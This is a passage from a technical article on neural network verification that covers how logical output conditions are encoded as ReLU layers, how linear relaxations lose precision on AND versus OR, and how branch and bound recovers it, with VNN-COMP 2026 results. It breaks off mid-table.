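DNNF produces a separate network for each disjunct. Agate, a verifier that David Shriver entered in VNN-COMP 2026, combines them into one model. Taking the minimum of the disjuncts' sums would achieve this, since the condition holds exactly when all the sums are positive. For DroNet, the combined output would be

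min(ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 + δ − s), ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(5 + δ + s)).

A combined model needs only one copy of the original network and one run of the verifier, but it adds a minimum to join the conditions with AND. A verifier that bounds this minimum has to relax it. Checking the conditions one at a time, as separate problems, avoids the minimum.

Agate came last in the competition's regular track with a score of 0. Ladner and colleagues count 254 instances that it verified, all proofs that no counterexample exists, and 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Shriver attributes part of the poor result to a last-minute bug, which he has since fixed, that made Agate write out invalid counterexamples. The count of 955 is consistent with this explanation, since two other entrants, CORA and NNV, confirmed 898 and 963 violations on the same track. Agate may therefore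 have detected many violations correctly but written invalid counterexamples for them.

Agate proved 254 instances using interval bounds and splitting the input region, while SuperSimple proved 544 using linear bounds without splitting. The competition results therefore don't separate the effect of combining the disjuncts from the effect of the bounding method. Shriver also calls Agate an early implementation.

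### Strict inequalities

Both constructions are exact for Boolean combinations of linear inequalities over the outputs, except on the boundary. Shriver and colleagues' algorithm could express every condition in 16 of the 17 benchmarks they checked.

The boundary is a problem because the negation of s ≤ 5 is s > 5, while a polytope in the form Ay ≤ b includes its edges. DNNF solves this for floating-point arithmetic by stepping to the next representable number. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for real numbers, since no real number comes immediately after 5. Many verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, so they could prove the modified problem even though s reaches a value between 5 and 5 + δ, which violates the original condition.

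It is safer to leave out δ and count s = 5 as a violation. Every proof is then valid, but the verifier may report a counterexample that the original condition allows. Bunel and colleagues make this choice when they search for inputs with g ≤ 0, even though their conditions use ≥ and so allow g = 0.

The boundary at g = 0 also caused errors in an experiment that used a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to look for violations in a collision-detection benchmark. Some variants stopped at the first solution with g = 0, and because of rounding errors, some of these solutions were not real counterexamples. Only the variant that kept minimising g solved the whole benchmark correctly.

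VNN-COMP 2026 puts borderline counterexamples in a separate category. If a counterexample meets the output constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but the organisers don't use that answer to mark another tool's proof as wrong. This tolerance is about 200 times as large as δ in the DroNet example, so the step to the next representable number is far smaller than the precision the competition uses to settle disputes.

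Equality is a harder case. "The output equals 5" means y ≥ 5 AND y ≤ 5, which gives g = min(y − 5, 5 − y) = −|y − 5|. Because g is never positive, a verifier that requires a positive bound can't prove the condition even when it is true. Users have to allow some slack, as in |y − 5| < 0.01. Benchmarks that compare a network with a compressed copy of itself do this by requiring the outputs to differ by less than a small ε.

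### Growth of normal forms

Converting a formula to disjunctive normal form can make it much longer. Suppose the condition is an OR of k pairs, each of the form "A and B". To violate it, an output must break at least one member of every pair, and there are 2^k ways to pick one from each. With 20 pairs, DNNF would build more than a million networks. Bunel and colleagues' construction keeps the original nesting and needs 39 pairwise maxima or minima.

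Most published conditions are much smaller than this. DroNet's has two disjuncts, and robustness for K classes has K − 1, one for each other class. "Class 3 never wins" has a single disjunct, because a violation requires class 3 to match or beat every other class at once. The conversion may also happen before a verifier receives the problem, since the specifications in VNN-COMP 2026 already came as ORs of ANDs.

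A short encoding can still be hard to verify. Bunel and colleagues' layers avoid writing out the 2^k cases, but a complete verifier may still have to check many of them when it splits on the appended ReLUs. The competition benchmark SAT ReLU also encodes logical formulas as small ReLU networks, but it is designed to expose bugs in verifiers by comparing their results with answers known in advance.

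### Quantifiers

A verification problem has one quantifier, "for every input in the region", outside the condition. The condition itself can contain quantifiers over classes. Because there are finitely many classes, "for every class" expands into an AND and "for some class" into an OR.

To check a condition about two inputs, such as "any two nearby images get the same class", the user can place two copies of the network side by side and treat both images as one long input. The appended layers then compare the outputs. DNNF combines different networks in the same way. Shriver and colleagues tested this with 291 conditions that compare two image classifiers. The attacks and random testing found violations, but none of the five verifiers could run, because they did not support networks with this structure.

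Neither construction can express a "there is" inside a "for every" when the "there is" ranges over a continuous set, as in "for every position of the drone, some steering angle avoids a collision". An OR over all steering angles would need a maximum over infinitely many numbers, which no finite number of pairwise maxima can compute in general. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't remove this limit, because Roy and colleagues define its assertions as quantifier-free.

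Conditions over time can be written as layers if the number of time steps is fixed. The one benchmark that Shriver and colleagues' algorithm could not express concerned adaptive cruise control, where the network acts repeatedly and the requirement covers the whole sequence of actions. They suggest unrolling the network, which means appending a new copy of it for every time step. The network to be verified therefore grows with each step.

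## What precision is lost when a logical layer is bounded?

The appended layers output a number with the right sign for every input, but a verifier based on linear bounds replaces each of their unstable ReLUs with a lower and an upper line. The verifier can adjust the slope λ of the lower line to suit the problem, but the ReLU's input interval [l, u] determines the upper line.

The connective decides which line the verifier has to use. Let d₁ and d₂ be the values of two rows minus their offsets. Then

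max(d₁, d₂) = d₂ + ReLU(d₁ − d₂)

min(d₁, d₂) = d₂ − ReLU(d₂ − d₁).

The verifier needs a lower bound on both the maximum and the minimum. The ReLU has coefficient +1 in the maximum, so the verifier uses its lower line, and −1 in the minimum, so the verifier uses its upper line. An OR is therefore bounded with the lower line, which is adjustable, and an AND with the upper line, which is fixed. The worked examples below, including their arithmetic, are not taken from published papers unless one is named.

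### OR uses the adjustable line

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let

d₁ = x + 0.2 and d₂ = −x + 0.2.

At least one of d₁ and d₂ is always 0.2 or more, so "d₁ > 0 or d₂ > 0" holds everywhere. Checking the rows separately cannot prove this, because the first falls to −0.8 at x = −1 and the second to −0.8 at x = 1.

With the maximum appended, the ReLU's input is d₁ − d₂ = 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. The lower line replaces the ReLU with λ · 2x, which gives

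max(d₁, d₂) ≥ −x + 0.2 + 2λx = (2λ − 1)x + 0.2.

The minimum of this expression is 0.2 − |2λ − 1|. A slope of 0 or 1 gives −0.8, no better than the separate rows. A slope of ½ gives the true minimum, 0.2, and any slope strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 is enough for a proof.

The slope has a simple meaning here, because

d₂ + λ(d₁ − d₂) = λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂.

This is a weighted average of the two rows, so it can never exceed the larger one. Slope 0 puts all the weight on d₂ and slope 1 puts it all on d₁, so each gives the same result as checking that row alone. When α-CROWN optimises the slopes, it in effect searches for weights that keep the average positive over the whole region. If it starts at λ = 0 in this example, the bound rises steadily until λ reaches ½.

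The same holds for longer ORs. With three rows, the lower lines give

max(max(d₁, d₂), d₃) ≥ μ(λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂) + (1 − μ)d₃,

where μ is the slope of the outer ReLU. The weights μλ, μ(1 − λ) and 1 − μ are never negative and add up to 1, and the two slopes can produce any such set of weights. The lower line also doesn't contain l or u. Loose intervals for the appended neurons therefore do little harm to an OR.

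A verifier with fixed slopes is sensitive to the order of the rows. Baader and colleagues show that rewriting ReLU(x) as the equivalent x + ReLU(−x) swaps the effects of slope 0 and slope 1. The same rewrite changes an appended maximum from d₂ + ReLU(d₁ − d₂) to d₁ + ReLU(d₂ − d₁). With the slope fixed at 0, the verifier tests d₂ in the first form and d₁ in the second. If only d₁ stays positive, only the second way of writing the OR leads to a proof.

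If a verifier accepts only a specification matrix, the user can try a weighted average by hand. For "class 3 never wins", the row (½, ½, −1) computes the average of y₁ and y₂ minus y₃. If its lower bound is positive, the larger of y₁ and y₂ must exceed y₃ everywhere. Appending the maximum as a layer is more convenient because the optimiser chooses the weights.

If the rows are linear functions of the input and the region is convex, then by the minimax theorem the best weighted average of the rows has the same minimum over the region as their maximum, so an appended OR loses no precision. Rows that pass through a network's hidden ReLUs are not linear, and even their best weighted average may have a lower minimum than their maximum, as an example below shows.

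### AND uses the rigid line

Now suppose d₁ and d₂ depend on different inputs, so that each ranges independently from 0.2 to 1.2. Checking the rows separately gives a lower bound of 0.2 for each, which is enough to prove "d₁ > 0 and d₂ > 0".

With the minimum appended, the ReLU's input d₂ − d₁ lies between −1 and 1. The upper line is (d₂ − d₁ + 1)/2, so

min(d₁, d₂) ≥ d₂ − (d₂ − d₁ + 1)/2 = (d₁ + d₂)/2 − ½.

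The lowest value of the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the proof fails. This bound also contains an average of the rows, minus a penalty that comes from the upper line. In general the penalty is −ul/(u − l), the height of the upper line at the point where the two rows are equal and the ReLU is zero. Optimising this neuron's slope doesn't improve the bound, because the bound doesn't use the lower line. Swapping the two rows gives the same bound. Only a narrower interval [l, u] makes the penalty smaller.

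The penalties add up when an AND has more rows. Suppose that every row ranges independently over [0.2, 1.2] and that the layers combine the rows in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, with CROWN bounds at every stage:

| Rows in the AND | Bound from separate rows | Bound from appended minima |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −1.05 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −2.175 |

A loose bound on one minimum widens the interval at the next ReLU, from [−1, 1] to [−1.5, 1.5] and then to [−2.25, 2.25]. Each stage therefore subtracts a penalty 1.5 times the previous one. An example of this size is realistic because robustness with ten classes is an AND of nine rows, although real margins share hidden neurons and do not vary independently.

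That independence matters a lot. If d₁ = 1.2 + x and d₂ = 1.2 − x, with x between −1 and 1, the average of the rows is always 1.2 and the penalty is 1, so the appended minimum gets a bound of 0.2, which is exact. This agrees with Baader and colleagues, who showed that a ReLU network can encode any convex piecewise linear function of a single input so that the triangle relaxation is exact. The same holds for concave functions such as this minimum. With two inputs, the relaxation can lose precision.

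For an AND at the top of a formula, the user should keep the rows and let the verifier bound each one. For an OR, the user should append a maximum and make sure the verifier optimises its slopes. A condition that joins several ORs with AND becomes one query per OR, each with its own maximum.

The VNN-COMP 2026 format suits this arrangement because its files describe counterexamples as ORs of ANDs. The desired condition is therefore an AND of ORs, and the verifier can prove each OR separately.

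### No arrangement of ReLUs removes the penalty

The formula d₂ + ReLU(d₁ − d₂) is only one way to build a maximum, but replacing it with a network that has more neurons or layers cannot make the bounds exact on every box of inputs. Baader and colleagues prove that, for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, the triangle relaxation gives an inexact lower or upper bound on at least one box.

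The proof assumes that such a network exists. A finite ReLU network divides its input plane into finitely many pieces and is linear on each. Therefore, some point on the diagonal x = y has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either switches exactly on the diagonal or doesn't switch at all. The proof then shifts and rescales the inputs so that this neighbourhood covers the square from −1 to 1 in both directions.

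Within the neighbourhood, Baader and colleagues simplify the network layer by layer. Each step keeps the function the same and leaves the triangle bounds as tight as before or tighter. What remains is a network with one ReLU,

b + w₁x + w₂y + α ReLU(x − y).

To equal max(x, y), it needs b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1, so it must be y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, where x and y both range from 0 to 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on the maximum is then

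y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1. If the simplified network isn't exact, the original one cannot have been exact either, which is the contradiction.

Only the upper bound loses precision. The triangle's lower bound on the unit square is 0, which is exact, and putting all the weight on the input with the higher lower bound makes it exact on any other box too. Verifying an AND requires an upper bound on a maximum, because min(d₁, d₂) = −max(−d₁, −d₂). The loss of precision shown by the theorem therefore affects appended ANDs but not appended ORs.

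The theorem rules out only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite earlier work showing how to approximate any continuous function with a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within a chosen error ε on every box. A user could in principle reduce the loss of precision by appending a much larger network. That network would only approximate the maximum, so the user would have to allow for the error in the condition. Keeping the rows separate avoids both problems for an ordinary AND.

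### Built-in maximum operators

The theorem covers networks made of ReLUs, but many verifiers also accept max-pooling as a built-in operation. A maximum never decreases when one of its inputs increases, so its exact range over a box runs from the largest of the inputs' lower bounds to the largest of their upper bounds. Interval bounds give this range in one step, and on the unit square it is [0, 1]. The theorem therefore does not apply to a built-in operator, provided that the verifier bounds it directly and tightly.

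A linear bound can match the bound from separate rows. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) introduces MaxLin, a verifier with its own linear bounds for max-pooling. Its upper bound uses the input xᵢ with the largest upper end, uᵢ, and the second-largest upper end, uⱼ. Unless xᵢ is certain to be the largest input, the bound is a line that rises from uⱼ at xᵢ = lᵢ to uᵢ at xᵢ = uᵢ. On the unit square both upper ends are 1, so the line is flat and the bound is exactly 1. In the AND example, the negated rows range over [−1.2, −0.2], so the bound on their maximum is −0.2. The minimum of the original rows is therefore at least 0.2, and the proof succeeds.

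Other verifiers may accept the max operator in the input file without bounding it as a single operation. The verifier described in *CAPM* (2024), which handles networks with max-pooling, splits each maximum into several ReLUs. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that max, unlike ReLU, has no agreed standard relaxation. In its worked example, changing the relaxation lowers the upper bound on an output from 7 to 6.5. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), by Salman and colleagues, notes that its relaxation for ReLU is the best possible convex one, but its relaxation for max-pooling is not.

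An encoding for mixed integer programs shows how the 1.5 can return. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), a later paper from Bunel's group, represents y = max(x₁, …, x_k) with one switch δᵢ per input. Exactly one switch is 1 and the others are 0, and the constraints are

y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (u − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ) for every i,

where u is an upper bound on all the inputs. The input whose switch is 1 has to equal the maximum, so the encoding is exact. A solver usually begins by letting the switches take fractional values. On the unit square, adding the two upper constraints then gives 2y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 1, which is precisely the triangle's bound, with its maximum of 1.5. With three inputs the corresponding figure is about 1.67. The extra constraint y ≤ u repairs this particular case and costs almost nothing.

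### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation is loose on the unit square because it depends only on the ReLU's own input, x₁ − x₂. It therefore doesn't capture the fact that the ReLU's output must be small when x₂ is large. A multi-neuron relaxation describes several neurons jointly and can capture such facts. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies how much this helps.

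One of their examples is the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the unit square. Let c be the ReLU's output. The triangle allows any c up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. A relaxation that also looks at x₂ can add

c ≤ 1 − x₂,

which is valid because x₁ is at most 1. The network's output is x₂ + c, so it is at most 1, and the bound is exact. By nesting maxima of two inputs, Mao and colleagues extend the result to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1.

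The same technique works for the AND example. Since d₁ and d₂ are both at least 0.2, ReLU(d₂ − d₁) is at most d₂ − 0.2. Adding this one inequality recovers all the lost precision, because it implies that d₂ − ReLU(d₂ − d₁) is at least 0.2.

An earlier multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, would not find the tighter bound, because it groups only unstable neurons. This example has just one, because the neuron that carries x₂ forward is stable, so k-ReLU falls back on the triangle relaxation and its bound of 1.5. Multi-neuron relaxations also take considerably more computation than single-neuron ones.

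Mao and colleagues then show that even the strongest possible multi-neuron relaxation that handles one layer at a time is inexact for some networks, and its error can be arbitrarily large. This relaxation describes all the neurons in a layer jointly and as tightly as any convex set can. The same is true of relaxations that cover several consecutive layers at once, unless they span the entire network. If a relaxation covers any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, inserting enough layers that merely copy their inputs separates two parts of the network that it would have needed to cover together.

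Their argument implies that if a network is split into a front part and a back part, a relaxation that works layer by layer cannot give bounds tighter than the range of values the back part takes over the convex hull of the front part's outputs, which is the smallest convex set containing them. With appended layers, the original network is the front part and the condition is the back part. The relaxation must therefore allow for values that lie between the network's actual outputs, even if no input produces them.

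For an OR this can be fatal. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the logits

y₁ = 2 − 2 ReLU(x), y₂ = 2 − 2 ReLU(−x), y₃ = 1.5.

One of y₁ and y₂ always equals 2, so class 3 never wins, and max(y₁ − y₃, y₂ − y₃) is 0.5 for every input. The outputs are (2, 0, 1.5) at x = −1 and (0, 2, 1.5) at x = 1. Their convex hull contains the midpoint (1, 1, 1.5), where the maximum is −0.5, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove the condition, however many neurons it treats together. Weighted averages fail for the same reason. The weight on class 1 would have to be above ¾ at x = −1 and below ¼ at x = 1, so no single weight works for the whole region.

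For an AND, the convex hull adds no false violations, because the minimum of several linear rows reaches its lowest value over the hull at a real output. An appended AND loses precision in the appended ReLUs, and a better relaxation of them or bounding each row separately will recover it. If an appended OR fails even with the best weights, it fails because the network's output set is not convex. A better treatment of the appended layer alone cannot fix this, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

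In theory, the loss of precision can also be avoided by replacing the network with an equivalent one. Mao and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network and every convex polytope of inputs, there is another network that computes the same function on that polytope and whose outputs their strongest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The proof adds a few layers that clip the output to the range between its true minimum and maximum. The clipping leaves real outputs unchanged but removes all the false values that the relaxation let through. The theorem about the maximum shows that single-neuron relaxations allow no comparable result.

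To build those layers, the user would already have to know the exact minimum. For an output condition, the verifier has to determine the sign of that minimum. Mao and colleagues say that the transformation is not practical. Their result concerns what rewriting could achieve in principle and does not show how to choose better appended layers.

### An OR of ANDs

Some conditions are an OR of ANDs, such as the one in the Yolo benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026. The benchmark uses a small version of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images and draws boxes around them. The network divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. For each box it outputs 25 numbers, which encode a confidence score, a classification and a position. Ladner and colleagues write that, under any small change to the image, at least one box must still predict the same object with a confidence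 above a threshold.

This condition is an OR over boxes. Each box contains an AND, because the confidence must be high enough and the right class must win. The adjustable line bounds the outer maximum, but the rigid one bounds each inner minimum, and the resulting loss of precision carries into the maximum.

A small example combines the two from earlier. Let x range from −1 to 1 and let s and t range from 0 to 1, all independently. Box A has the rows

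a₁ = x + 0.2 + s and a₂ = x + 0.2 + t,

and box B has the rows

b₁ = −x + 0.2 + s and b₂ = −x + 0.2 + t.

Box A detects the object whenever x is at least 0, and box B does so whenever x is at most 0. The condition therefore holds everywhere, and the true minimum of max(min(a₁, a₂), min(b₁, b₂)) is 0.2. The lower bound depends on how the user presents the condition:

| Method | Best lower bound |
|---|---|
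| Rows of a single box, checked separately | −0.8 |
| Minima built from ReLUs inside the maximum | −0.3 |
| Built-in minima with MaxLin's bound inside the maximum | −0.8 |
| Four ORs, checked separately | 0.2 |

The first method requires the same box to detect the object throughout the region, which neither box does here. When one box does, the first method is the best choice because an AND of rows needs no appended ReLUs.

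With ReLUs, each inner minimum becomes the average of its two rows minus a penalty of ½. Averaging the two boxes then cancels x, as in the first OR example, but the penalty remains and the bound is −0.3. MaxLin's bound is looser, although it was exact for the plain AND. Both rows of a box have the same lower end, −0.8, so MaxLin replaces the minimum with that constant. This removes the dependence on x that would have allowed terms to cancel in the outer average. A bound that is exact over a box can therefore give a looser result when another layer follows.

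The last method rewrites the condition as an AND of ORs. "(a₁ and a₂) or (b₁ and b₂)" becomes four ORs that must all hold, one for each way to pick a row from A and a row from B. In each OR, x cancels when the two rows are averaged, and the average is at least 0.2, so all four proofs succeed without a penalty.

The number of ORs grows exponentially, as with the normal forms in the previous section. With two rows per box, all 845 boxes would give 2⁸⁴⁵ ORs. A user can reduce this number by keeping only a few promising boxes, such as those that detect the object most confidently in the original image. Dropping boxes from an OR makes the condition harder to satisfy, so a proof for the few boxes also holds for all 845. This approach fails if some changed image makes all the chosen boxes miss the object while another box detects it. In that case, the user has to append the inner minima and accept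 the loss of precision, or use a verifier that can reduce the loss by splitting cases or relaxing neurons jointly.

The competition results show that leading verifiers can solve some instances with conditions of this kind, but not how much precision is lost by bounding the logical layers. The Yolo benchmark had 72 instances, with a total time limit of six hours. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, scored 2344 of a possible 2400 points over the 24 benchmarks of the regular track. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so α,β-CROWN must have scored at least 44 on Yolo. That score is relative to the best entrant and counts counterexamples as well as proofs. Measuring the precision lost at the inner ANDs would require running the same verifier on the same images with the condition written in different ways.

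## Does branch and bound recover the lost precision?

Given enough time, branch and bound recovers all the precision that a verifier loses by relaxing ReLUs. In each case it creates, some ReLUs are linear and need no relaxation. The appended layers for AND, OR and NOT contain the same operations as the network, so a verifier can split them in the same way. However, the number of cases can double with each additional ReLU.

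### Looseness from hidden layers

Some of the loss arises before the condition's layers begin. Let x range from −1 to 1, let h = ReLU(x), and suppose that the network outputs both x and h. The condition is

x < −0.1 OR x > 0.1 OR h < 0.4.

It holds for every input, because h is at most 0.1 when x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The three rows are

d₁ = −x − 0.1, d₂ = x − 0.1, d₃ = 0.4 − h,

and their maximum never falls below 0.15, its value at x = 0.25.

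The triangle relaxation of h has the upper line (x + 1)/2, so it includes the point x = 0, h = 0.5. No input produces this point, and all three rows equal −0.1 there. If the appended layers express the condition correctly for every pair of outputs, their result at this point can't be positive. A verifier that works from the triangle relaxation therefore can't prove the condition, however the user writes the OR. Optimising the slopes of the appended maximum raises the bound only to −0.1.

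Splitting the ReLU at x = 0 settles the question:

| Case | Value of h | Row or average that proves it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | d₃ = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x ≥ 0 | x | average of d₂ = x − 0.1 and d₃ = 0.4 − x | 0.15 |

In the second case x cancels from the average, and the bound equals the true minimum. The verifier doesn't have to split the appended ReLUs, because the adjustable lower line is enough for an OR once h is exact.

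### The procedure

Bunel and colleagues describe branch and bound as a loop over a list of subproblems. The list starts with the whole problem, and the verifier repeats three steps:

1. Take a subproblem off the list and split it.
2. Compute a lower bound on the final output for each part.
3. Discard the parts with a positive bound and put the others back on the list.

Meanwhile it searches for a real input that violates the condition, which would end the loop. If the list becomes empty, the condition holds.

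To split an unstable ReLU with input v, the verifier considers the case v ≤ 0, where the ReLU outputs 0, and the case v ≥ 0, where it outputs v. The splitting rule and bounding method affect the verifier's speed but not its correctness. Reluplex, for example, keeps a trial value for every neuron, repairs values that contradict each other, and splits only the ReLUs it has repaired too often. Its relaxation is looser than the triangle because it replaces the sloping upper line with the constant u. Planet, another early complete verifier, uses the triangle. Both use conflict analysis, a technique from logic solvers, to record combinations of splits that cannot lead to a counterexample and skip them later.

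The procedure is complete for piecewise-linear networks and conditions because there are only finitely many ReLUs to split. If the network and its appended layers contain k unstable ReLUs, then after at most k splits along any path, every ReLU is linear and the subproblem is a linear program, which a solver can minimise exactly. There are at most 2^k such subproblems, so the loop ends with a proof or a counterexample. A formula with N inequalities adds N − 1 ReLUs, which multiply the worst-case number of subproblems by up to 2^(N−1).

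The final linear program has to include the split constraints as well as the simplified ReLUs. Take the case x ≥ 0 again, and suppose that the verifier splits the appended maximum instead of optimising its slope. The maximum of d₂ and d₃ is

0.4 − x + ReLU(2x − 0.5).

When this ReLU outputs zero, the maximum is 0.4 − x, which falls to −0.6 at x = 1. But x = 1 belongs to the other case, because the ReLU outputs zero only when 2x − 0.5 ≤ 0. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds the constraint to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

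0.4 − x ≥ 0.4 − x + β(2x − 0.5).

This is valid because the added term is never positive in this case. With β = ½, x cancels and the bound is 0.15. The verifier can search for a good β by gradient steps, as it does for the slopes.

### Splitting the condition or the network

One split recovers the lost precision in the AND example from the previous section, where d₁ and d₂ range independently from 0.2 to 1.2 and the appended minimum has a lower bound of −0.3. In each case of the split, the minimum equals either d₁ or d₂, and both are at least 0.2.

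The repair takes more work with more rows. For eight such rows, the verifier can start with the outermost minimum and keep splitting until each case contains one row. The bounds for groups of eight, four and two rows are all negative, so it needs seven splits and fifteen bound computations. The final eight cases are the same eight rows that the user could have supplied separately. A good encoding therefore still matters when the verifier is complete, because a poor one uses up time that the verifier could spend on the network.

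Splitting the condition's ReLUs is not always enough. An earlier example had the logits

y₁ = 2 − 2 ReLU(x), y₂ = 2 − 2 ReLU(−x), y₃ = 1.5,

and the condition that class 3 never wins. The obstacle was the false output (1, 1, 1.5), which lies halfway between two real ones. Splitting the appended maximum creates the cases y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₂ ≥ y₁. The false output satisfies both, so neither case excludes it.

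The verifier has to split the network's own ReLUs. When x ≤ 0, y₁ is exactly 2, and when x ≥ 0, y₂ is exactly 2, so one row is enough to prove each case. Whether one split is enough depends on how much the verifier recomputes afterwards. Many verifiers save time by updating only the interval of the neuron they just split. After splitting ReLU(x), they would still treat ReLU(−x) as unstable in the case x ≥ 0 and have to split it too.

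Some verifiers split the input region instead. PyRAT, which came third in VNN-COMP 2026, splits the input region for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

### Sine, multiplication and other operations

The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, because it is linear on both sides, but a sine or a sigmoid is still curved after any split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin et al., 2024) extends branch and bound to such operations with a method called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB divides a neuron's interval [l, u] at a chosen point p into [l, p] and [p, u], and bounds the operation on each part with its own, tighter pair of lines.

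GenBaB chooses p to minimize the total area between the upper and lower lines over the two parts. It solves this problem in advance for a grid of values of l and u and stores the answers in a lookup table. Building the table took from 49 seconds for sigmoid to 761 seconds for an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences. Each model needs only one table, however many inputs the user checks.

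GenBaB can split the interval of either input to a multiplication. The error of the multiplication's linear bounds is proportional to the product of the two interval widths, so halving one interval halves the error. If several operations share an input, splitting that input tightens the bounds on all of them.

The verifier must also choose which neuron to split. Computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. It recomputes the lines for the operations that follow the candidate neuron, then uses linear bounds saved during the first attempt to go directly to the network's input.

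Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on robustness for CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that plain CROWN could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. The baseline is α,β-CROWN with optimised slopes but no splitting:

| Network | Images left to verify | Verified without splitting | Verified by GenBaB |
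|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 4 | 22 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 100 | 9 | 14 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 65 |

Most of the transformers' gains, which look the most impressive, come from ordinary ReLU splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs in these networks verifies 47 and 63 images, and the extension to other operations adds two in each case. The sine, sigmoid and GeLU networks have no ReLUs to split, so their gains depend entirely on the extension.

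For the smaller sine network, Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB with parts switched off. A basic version, which always splits intervals in the middle and uses an older rule to pick neurons, verified 9 images. The new rule raised this to 56, and adding optimised split points raised it to 60, so most of the improvement came from picking better neurons to split.

Splitting helped less on some networks trained on handwritten digits. For one tanh network, the number of verified images was 65 out of 100 with or without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose for splitting to tighten enough in time.

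Most of these experiments measure precision lost inside the network, because encoding robustness adds only linear rows at the end. But GenBaB treats the network and the output condition as one graph of operations, so it can also split a sine or a product in the condition. On a power-flow benchmark whose physical constraints are part of that graph, it proved all 22 instances that have no known counterexample, compared with 16 when it didn't split.

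### The guarantee for curved operations

A proof by GenBaB is still sound, because every bound it uses is valid. The method is not complete in the earlier sense, because a sine is still curved after any finite number of splits. The loop ends when it has proved every case or run out of time, and Shi and colleagues do not claim a stronger guarantee.

A constructed example shows what remains. Suppose that a network squares its input x in two places, with x between −1 and 1, and that the condition's layers compute

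g = x² − x² + m

for some constant m > 0. The true value is always m, but the verifier relaxes the two squares separately. On an interval of width w, no pair of lines gives a better bound than m − w²/4. Without splitting, w is 2 and the bound is m − 1. Every halving of the intervals divides the error by four, so m = 0.01 takes 16 equal intervals and m = 0.0001 takes 128.

If a condition holds by a positive margin, a verifier that keeps splitting every relaxed operation will in principle prove it, but the number of cases grows as the margin shrinks. If the true minimum is exactly zero, the bound in this example approaches zero from below and never reaches it. Allowing a small tolerance, such as proving g > −0.001 instead, gives an answer after finitely many splits. For piecewise-linear operations, the number of cases has a limit regardless of the margin.

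### Compiled formulas keep their difficulty

Even for ReLUs, branch and bound can take impractically long to reach that limit, because a ReLU network can encode a hard logical problem. A verifier that handles all ReLU networks must therefore be able to solve that problem too.

The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three literals, which are variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "r₁ or r₂ or r₃" becomes

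1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃).

This is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The translation negates a variable by replacing r with 1 − r.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the encoding has to rule those out. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which builds 96 test problems in this way, uses the condition

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

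Between 0 and 1, the left-hand side rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0, so the condition holds only at the two ends.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 contains 100 networks built on the same principle, half from satisfiable formulas and half from unsatisfiable ones. Ladner and colleagues report that each formula has v variables, where v is between 2 and 100, and between v and 5v clauses. A network for c clauses has c + 2v hidden neurons, so the largest can have 700. A counterexample is an input for which the first output is at least 1, meaning that every clause is true, and the second is at most 0, meaning that every input is 0 or 1. A counterexample is therefore a satisfying assignment, so proving the network safe means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

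The second requirement has no effect under the triangle relaxation. For x between 0 and 1, the upper line of ReLU(2x − 1) is x, so the relaxed value of x − ReLU(2x − 1) can be 0 for every x. A verifier without splitting therefore cannot rule out x = ½ for all variables. The literals of a three-variable clause then add up to 1.5, which is enough for the clause to count as true. Every clause counts as true if each contains at least two different variables, and in that case bounds based on the triangle cannot prove that the formula is unsatisfiable.

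The competition results mostly fit this analysis:

| Verifier | Proofs (of 50) | Counterexamples (of 50) | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
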